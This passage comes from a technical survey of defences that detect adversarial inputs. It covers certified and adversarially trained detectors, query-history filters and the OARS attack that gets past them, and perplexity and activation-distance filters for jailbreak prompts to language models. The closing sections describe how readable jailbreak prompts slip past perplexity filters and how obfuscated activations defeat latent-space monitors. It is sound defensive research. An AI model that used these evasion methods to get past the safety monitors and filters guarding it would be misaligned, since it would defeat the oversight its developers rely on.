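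This weakens the plausibility check, because a slow robust classifier might be easier to obtain than a fast one. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether it is, and gives two reasons to doubt it. First, earlier researchers proved that on one artificial task, a more robust classifier needs more data however much computation is available. Second, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images. The difficulty is extending that robustness to new images, and more computation does not obviously help.

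*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) constructs a task on which, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender that does extra computation after seeing the input is more robust than any fixed model with the same training budget. Slow inference can therefore help in principle, but the task is artificial. It is also generative, with many valid answers for each input, whereas Tramèr's argument concerns classification.

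Gluch and colleagues also study classification, but in a setting that Tramèr's theorem does not cover, where attackers may send any input and both sides have limited computing power. They prove that every learnable task has either a single attack that fools every weaker defender or a single defence that withstands every weaker attacker, provided the stronger side has roughly the square of the weaker side's resources. When such an attack exists, the weaker defenders flag its inputs about as often as natural ones.

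The theorem also applies only to distances that satisfy the triangle inequality, which the proof needs in order to add two steps of ε/2. Adversarial patches do not satisfy it. Suppose the size of a patch is the number of pixels it covers, and an attacker covers a 5×5 block in one corner and then another in the opposite corner. Each step has size 25, but no single patch of 50 pixels could cover both blocks. The theorem therefore cannot be used to judge claims about patch detectors.

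The theorem does not show that detection is impossible, either. If robust classifiers at ε/2 improve, so do slow robust detectors at ε. The theorem also allows for tasks that have an efficient robust detector but no efficient robust classifier, because the detector would imply only a slow classifier.

### Certified detection of altered images

Certified defences are easier to compare, because a better attack cannot lower a proven figure. The certificates for out-of-distribution detection described earlier cover attacks that start from unfamiliar images, but a filter against misclassification needs a certificate for altered images of familiar classes. For an ordinary classifier, the defender has to prove that the right class has the highest score everywhere within the budget. With a reject option, the defender only has to prove that each wrong class always scores below either the right class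 or "reject".

Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) at half the L∞ budget.

| Detector's budget | Certified detector | Classifier's budget | Certified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

The figures match to within two percentage points, as would be expected if detection were possible at exactly twice the distance of classification. The reverse theorem already showed that the classifier could be turned into a slow detector that achieves 39% at 8/255. The certified detector does not improve on that figure, but it runs efficiently.

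Two pairs of figures are limited evidence, and extra computing time clearly helps with certification. Given unlimited time, a defender could certify any robust classifier by checking every point within the perturbation budget. A certified detector that far exceeded the classifier's figure would therefore have been less surprising than an uncertified detector that did. Still, the certified figures are far below the 80% or 90% that some uncertified detectors' results implied.

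A certified classifier can also act as a detector. The defender accepts an input only if the certificate shows that the label stays constant within ε/2 of it. This replaces the computationally infeasible search in the reverse construction with a fast calculation, but it rejects some extra clean inputs, because certification can fail to prove robustness even where the classifier is robust.

### A verifier trained against adaptive attacks

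The obvious way to make a detector robust is to train it on attacks that target it, as engineers do with robust classifiers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did this with a second network, the verifier, which checks an ordinary classifier's label. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, which stays fixed.

The method first builds an activation signature for each class. It attacks the classifier to produce images wrongly assigned to the class, then selects up to 256 activations that best separate these images from genuine images of the class. The signature records the typical value and spread of each selected activation on the genuine images.

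Each training step then creates an adversarial image u from a clean image with label y, using seven steps of projected gradient descent within an L∞ budget of 8/255:

minimise L(f(u), r) − L(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r).

Here f is the classifier, g the verifier, r the target label and L the cross-entropy loss. The first term pushes the classifier to output r, and the second pushes the verifier away from the true label. G is large when the activations differ from the signature of class r, so the third term makes the image's activations resemble those of a normal member of that class. The verifier is then trained to give u its original label y, to label clean images correctly, and to stay close to the classifier's outputs on them.

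In use, the system no longer needs the signatures. The anomaly score is 1 minus the probability the verifier assigns to the classifier's label. If the classifier outputs "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.03, the score is 0.97. Each class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images score above it.

The table gives results under white-box attacks on both networks. The L∞ attack is projected gradient descent at 8/255, and the L2 attack is a version of Carlini–Wagner with a budget of 3.0. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes. As before, the bypass rate counts only attacks that fooled the classifier.

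| Dataset | Clean images rejected | L∞ attacks caught at 5% false positives | L∞ bypass rate | L2 bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.55% | 38.8% | 57.2% | 95.6% |
| SVHN | 5.13% | 41.7% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| STL-10 | 5.32% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 37.6% |

Direct L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 bypassed confidence, energy, a form of Mahalanobis distance and a detector trained on activations 98% to 100% of the time each. The verifier is much better, but more than half of the attacks still get past it. The two L∞ columns do not add up to 100% because the bypass rates use the separate threshold for each class.

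Two L∞ attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far had not used in training gave almost the same results. These attacks had the same budget and also targeted the detector, so they are a mild test of generalisation. The L2 attack was a harder test. On CIFAR-10, the verifier caught 2.7% of those images at a 5% false positive rate, fewer than random rejection would catch. The L2 budget was large for CIFAR-10, where an L∞ change of 8/255 has an L2 distance of at most 1.74. STL-10 photographs are originally larger, so the same L2 budget may allow a smaller change to each pixel, which could explain the better result on STL-10.

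The signatures did not make the verifier more robust. Removing them lowered the CIFAR-10 bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1%, although it also lowered the verifier's accuracy on clean images. Removing the training on adaptive attacks raised the bypass rate to 99.8%. The protection therefore comes from adversarial training, in which the verifier learns to recover the correct label of an attacked image. The detector is an adversarially trained classifier whose output the system uses only to accept or reject inputs.

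The verifier has lower clean accuracy, as such classifiers usually do. On the same 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was right 93.4% of the time and the verifier 85.7%, so they must disagree on at least 7.7% of the images. To reject only about 5.5%, the system has to accept some images for which the verifier ranks a different label first. An attacker can exploit this tolerance, because an adversarial image may pass even if the verifier does not rank the wrong label first. The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness therefore becomes one between false positives and missed attacks.

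The verifier's claims pass the plausibility check easily. On CIFAR-10, the clean error is 7.02%, so the L∞ results give

100% − 5.55% − 57.23% − 7.02% ≈ 30%

at 8/255, compared with about 79% for classifiers at 4/255 in Tramèr's survey. Such a modest result would not imply any breakthrough, and it is more believable for that reason.

The verifier's 30% is also lower than what a single network can achieve at the full budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network of similar size, with no detector or option to reject. The 30% is a pessimistic estimate because the formula may count some images twice. If the three kinds of error were independent, the verifier's figure would be about 38%, still below 46.95%. However, the attacks on the verifier only targeted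 labels chosen in advance. An attacker who tried every wrong label for each image and kept the best result would do at least as well, so the true figure may be lower than either estimate.

The two-network system accepts and correctly labels at least 87.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images, about two percentage points more than the verifier labels correctly by itself.

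## Filters in use: hidden details, query histories and text prompts

Most of the attacks in earlier sections assumed that the attacker can read the filter's parameters. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can keep those parameters secret. The attacker can then either build a similar system and attack that, or send the real system many inputs and learn from its outputs. Hiding the parameters does little against the first approach if the copy is good, and filters that detect repeated queries address only the second.

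### Attacking a copy of the filter

To measure how much secrecy helps the defender, Carlini and Wagner trained the defender's system on one half of the training data and a limited-knowledge attacker's copy on the other half. For the density score, they gave the defender 95% of the data and the attacker 5%. The results below are all for MNIST.

| Filter | Success of transferred attacks | Cost in distortion |
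|---|---|---|
| Extra output class (Grosse) | 98% | 4% more than against an undefended network with hidden parameters |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen) | 84%, or 98% with high-confidence examples | 28% more for the higher rate |
| Dropout uncertainty | 90%, or 98% with a larger change | 15% more for the higher rate |
| Kernel density | Still succeeds (no rate given) | None beyond the white-box attack |

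The first row shows why the comparison needs an undefended network. The attack on Grosse's system needed a mean L2 distortion of 2.26 with full knowledge and 5.3 when secrecy limited the attacker to a copy. The filter accounts for only 0.2 of the 5.3, because the same secrecy raised the distortion needed against a network with no filter to 5.1.

A defender can keep almost nothing about the density score secret. The attacker in this test already had the classifier, which computes the features, and lacked only the defender's training images. Five percent of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 3,000, which is enough to show where each class lies in feature space. Borji's attack on a separately fitted Mahalanobis detector worked for much the same reason.

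These attackers all had good copies. An attacker with a worse copy should do worse, and a more recent test gives some idea of how much.

### A filter for manipulated web pages

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What You See Is Not What AI Gets*, study web pages that look ordinary to people but mislead the AI systems that read them. These systems look for deceptive designs that push users into giving up personal data, such as a cookie banner with a prominent "accept" button and a faint "refuse". An attacker can make them miss such designs by adding noise to a page's screenshot or by adding text that only software can read.

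Their filter is an EfficientNet-V2-L image classifier that they fine-tuned to label each screenshot as original or generated. It blocks those it labels as generated before they reach a multimodal language model that looks for deceptive designs. The filter blocked 91% of pages that an image generator had redrawn in full. Its micro-averaged F1 score was 0.902, which equals accuracy here, so it mislabelled about one screenshot in ten. If the errors fall evenly on both classes, it would also block about one original page in ten.

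In the adaptive test, which the researchers call grey-box, the attacker knows that the filter is in place and what family of architecture it uses, but does not have its weights and cannot compute its gradients. The attacker therefore uses substitute encoders (ResNet-152, ConvNeXt and OpenCLIP) to change the manipulated screenshot so that its features move closer to those of the original. The page must still look the same to a person and still mislead the language model. Of the transferred attacks, 19.6% passed the filter, and 8.4% both passed it and misled the model. Adding a warning to the model's instructions lowered the 8.4% to 7.6%.

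The substitutes probably account for much of the gap between 19.6% and the 84% to 98% from 2017. Carlini and Wagner's attacker trained the same kind of filter in the same way. None of the three substitutes here is an EfficientNet, and an EfficientNet fine-tuned on similar pairs of original and generated screenshots would be a closer copy. The attack also relied on transfer alone, without using the real filter's answers.

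That second restriction is hard to justify for this system. Shi and colleagues exclude white-box attacks because the filter runs on the user's side and its weights are not exposed. But software on users' machines is usually easier to obtain than software on a company's server. An attacker could install it, test pages on it without limit, and perhaps extract the weights.

Surprisingly, the attack seems to have worked less often when it was adapted to the filter. When the manipulations weren't designed to evade the filter, the full defence found only 41% to 66% of the deceptive designs, depending on the manipulation. This suggests that they worked on a third or more of the pages, compared with 8.4% for the adaptive attack. The two measures may count blocked pages differently, and the language model misses some designs even on untouched pages. If these factors don't explain the gap, knowing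 about the filter made the attack weaker, which in other evaluations has been a sign of a badly optimised attack.

### Detecting near-duplicate queries

An attacker without a good copy can query the real classifier. Some services return class probabilities, and an attack can then estimate a gradient from them. The NES attack (named after natural evolution strategies, the search method it uses) adds random noise to the current image n times and computes

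∇L ≈ (1 / (σn)) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ,

where uᵢ is the ith noise pattern, σ its size and L the loss the attacker reads off the answers. Noise that raises the loss gets a large weight, so the average points uphill. Other attacks need only the label. HopSkipJump searches for a point on the decision boundary, estimates the boundary's direction from the labels of nearby points, takes a step and repeats. Both kinds may send thousands of almost identical images to make one adversarial example.

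A detector can look for this repetition by checking whether an input is too similar to an earlier one, rather than whether it is unlike the training data. The first such detector, by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, kept a query history for each account and banned an account whose queries were too similar. An attacker can respond by opening more accounts. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that six ordinary query attacks each succeeded on at least 98% of CIFAR-10 images while using between 2 and 21 accounts.

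Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, closed that gap with one history for all users. Their system works as follows:

1. Round each pixel value down to a multiple of 50, so that 112 and 118 both become 100.
2. Cut the list of rounded values into short windows, 20 values long for CIFAR-10, and compute a cryptographic hash of each window. The hash is a code that changes completely if any value in the window changes.
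3. Keep 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the query if at least half of its fingerprint matches that of an earlier query.

A rough calculation suggests that Blacklight catches small changes but misses larger ones. If an attacker changes every value by 1 and the values are spread evenly, each has a 1 in 50 chance of moving to a different multiple of 50. A window of 20 values stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about two thirds of the fingerprint matches and Blacklight rejects the query. If every value changes by 5, that chance rises to 1 in 10, only 12% of the windows stay the same, and the query gets through.

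The first results were very good because attacks usually make small changes. Li and colleagues report that Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries and cut their success rate to 0% by rejecting each detected query. The system clears its query history every day or two to save space, but an attacker who stopped at each detection and waited for the next reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

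Feng and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defense. One countermeasure from earlier work, query blinding, randomly rotates, shifts or zooms each image before sending it. They confirmed that this mostly fails, because a transformation strong enough to hide the similarity between queries also degrades the information in the model's answers. The exception was the Square attack, which changes random square patches of an image. With blinding, it succeeded on 33% of CIFAR-10 images in an average of two queries, too few for a query history to be of much use.

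### Using rejections as information

Whenever Blacklight rejects a query, the attacker learns that the image was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues exploit this with Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), a two-part addition to existing query attacks.

The first part finds how different the queries need to be for the filter to accept them. The attack sends 20 noisy copies of an image and counts the rejections, then adds noise if there are too many and reduces it if there are few. Ten rounds of this binary search find roughly the smallest noise that the filter accepts. The second part runs the ordinary attack at that noise level and replaces any rejected query with a new random one. OARS adjusts the step size and the search for the decision boundary in the same way.

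More noise gives a coarser estimate of the gradient because it averages the slope over a wider region. The attack only works if some noise level is large enough to get queries past the filter and small enough to give a useful estimate. Such a level existed for Blacklight in most cases. The table gives the success rate on 100 images per dataset, with the mean number of queries for successful attacks in brackets. Without OARS, all six attacks had a success rate of 0%.

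| Attack with OARS | What it reads | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | 99% (1,540) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Probabilities | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | Label | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Label | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | Label | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

The attacker did not need to know which filter was in use, or whether there was one. On each of three image datasets, at least one attack also succeeded 99% or more of the time against PIHA, a similar system with a different kind of hash. Combining the two systems on CIFAR-10 still let through 63% to 95% of attacks.

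A stricter threshold did not stop the attacks either. Feng and colleagues made Blacklight reject queries that were less similar to earlier ones, but the attacks found the new threshold and added more noise, and every one still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Blacklight's false positive rate on about a million small photographs rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. At those rates, a service with a million clean queries a day would reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000.

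The filter could hide its decisions by answering suspicious queries with random labels. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker might recognise random answers from their statistics. An honest user who sent the same unaltered photograph twice could also get a wrong label, which is the error the filter is meant to prevent.

### Cost and prevention

Blacklight does make attacks more expensive. NES needs about 900 queries against an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier and about 1,500 with OARS against one protected by Blacklight. Commercial services charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the 600 extra queries cost less than a dollar. The largest increase Feng and colleagues report is about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

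Whether that is enough depends on what the adversarial example is worth to the attacker. It might deter someone who needs a new image for every small fraud, but it won't deter someone who needs only one image to get past a face-recognition system. A test that stops after a fixed number of queries can't show that the defense prevents attacks, because an attacker may be able to make more queries and succeed.

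Besides using up a query, a rejection could also help expose the attacker. OARS triggers many rejections while it searches for the threshold, and an operator who investigated them might find the attacker before the attack is finished. But the operator would have to distinguish these rejections from false alarms, and attackers can spread their queries over many accounts.

An attacker who works on a copy of the model sends the service no queries until the end, when one may be enough, so the query history contains no sign of the attack. Li and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues, leave such attacks to other defences, such as adversarial training. A service that installs only a query detector therefore makes query-based attacks harder but does nothing to stop attacks through a copy.

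### A detector that reports resisting OARS

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposes a detector with two phases. The first looks for similar queries, much as Blacklight does, but rounds more coarsely, to multiples of 80, and with some randomness. The coarser rounding forces an attacker to add more noise to make queries look different, and the randomness makes the threshold harder to learn.

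Coarser rounding also flags more innocent queries, so the second phase checks whether a group of similar queries behaves like an attack. It takes the classifier's probability for one class over the whole group, in order of arrival. For successive frames from a fixed camera, that probability should vary without a pattern. In an attack, each query builds on earlier answers, so the probability should drift. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, which measures how strongly the values in a series are correlated with the ones before them. With n values and a correlation of ρ between neighbours, its simplest form is

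Q = n(n + 2) · ρ² / (n − 1).

For 15 queries with a correlation of 0.6, Q is 6.6, a value it would exceed by chance about 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, Q is 1.6, which it would exceed by chance about 20% of the time. The detector flags a group when this probability is below 2.5%, so it would flag the first group and accept the second.

This does help with innocent duplicates. Lee and colleagues gave each system 100 sequences of frames from fixed cameras. Blacklight at its default settings flagged all 100 in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test, while the new detector flagged none. So Blacklight's false positive rate of 0.2% applies to unrelated photographs, and the rate could be close to 100% for a customer with a security camera. On a mixture of attacks, photographs and camera frames, the new detector caught every attack query on CIFAR-10 with no false alarms. On ImageNet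 its average false positive rate was 6%, which is still far too high for a busy service.

The evidence that it resists OARS is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary against only the first phase, on 20 images from each dataset, and neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their version of OARS also had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98% for the same two attacks in a few thousand queries. The failure of Lee and colleagues' version therefore doesn't show that Blacklight's successor resists OARS.

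The ImageNet result is stronger evidence, because the same attacks did succeed there against Blacklight, on 35% and 55% of images. Still, zero successes on 20 images is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The query limit was also low. Boundary needed 30,000 to 35,000 queries in the same experiments with no defence, so the attack counted as a failure if the filter raised that number by more than about half. Lee and colleagues themselves say that the result does not rule out successful attacks and that the number of queries needed would rise.

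Faster attacks are a more obvious threat, and the OARS test did not include them. The second phase needs at least 15 similar queries, and the full detector took about 20 on average to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, but the Square attack with blinding sometimes finishes in two queries. The test also did not include an attack on the second phase. The noisy copies that an attack uses to estimate one gradient don't depend on each other's answers, so the attacker can send them in any order and mix in unrelated images, which might hide the drift.

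### Perplexity filters for prompts

Feng and colleagues also tested Blacklight on a text classifier, where it cut the success rate of a word-substitution attack from 100% to 0%. A version of OARS raised the rate back to 78%, but changed a fifth of the words on average. Filters for prompts to large language models more often score each prompt on its own, as the image detectors do. Here the attacker instead tries to make the model produce something its developers trained it to refuse.

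The simplest score is perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a probability based on the tokens before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ ).

A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above a threshold. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If the last two probabilities are 0.001 instead, the perplexity is 53. Like the kernel density score for images, the filter is a density detector, because it rejects text to which the model assigns low probability.

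Some automated attacks add a suffix of near-random tokens to a request. Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a prompt, so a long prompt can hide the suffix. If 90 ordinary tokens have a probability of 0.1 each and 10 gibberish tokens have 0.0001 each, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20, compared with 10 without the suffix. Windowed perplexity scores each short stretch separately and uses the highest score, which in this example is 10,000 for a window containing only gibberish. However, each additional window adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of ten windows in a clean prompt independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would reject almost 10% of clean prompts.

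Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested both versions in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). Both caught all the gibberish suffixes but also flagged about one in ten ordinary user requests. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas also found that false positives were a serious problem for a plain threshold, and they got better results from a small classifier that used the prompt's length as well as its perplexity. Language models assign low probability to much legitimate text, including computer code, tables, misspellings and less common languages.

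More fundamentally, a perplexity threshold cannot separate harmful requests from harmless ones when both are in clear, grammatical English, because such text has low perplexity whatever its content. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues reported in *AutoDAN* (2023) that automated attacks can also produce readable prompts that pass perplexity filters. Keeping the filter secret is unlikely to help much, because different language models assign low perplexity to largely the same text.

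### Distance scores on a language model's activations

Other filters use the model's internal activations. The defender records the activations at some layer for a set of ordinary prompts, then rejects a new prompt if the Mahalanobis distance between its activations and the recorded ones is too large. This can catch fluent adversarial prompts, because activations also reflect the subject of a request and how it is framed. For the same reason, it can reject a harmless prompt on a subject missing from the reference set.

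The error rates can depend heavily on which examples are in the reference set, as they did for the jailbreak detector in *Beyond AUROC*. An operator should therefore refit such a filter on several samples of its own traffic and check how much the error rates vary before choosing a threshold.

Secrecy matters more for these scores than for perplexity, because an attacker needs the model's weights to compute them exactly. A company that offers its model only through an interface can withhold the weights, but anyone can download an open model's weights. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues reported in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that attackers with access to the weights could often cut the detection rate of activation-based monitors from 100% to 0% and still succeed 90% of the time.
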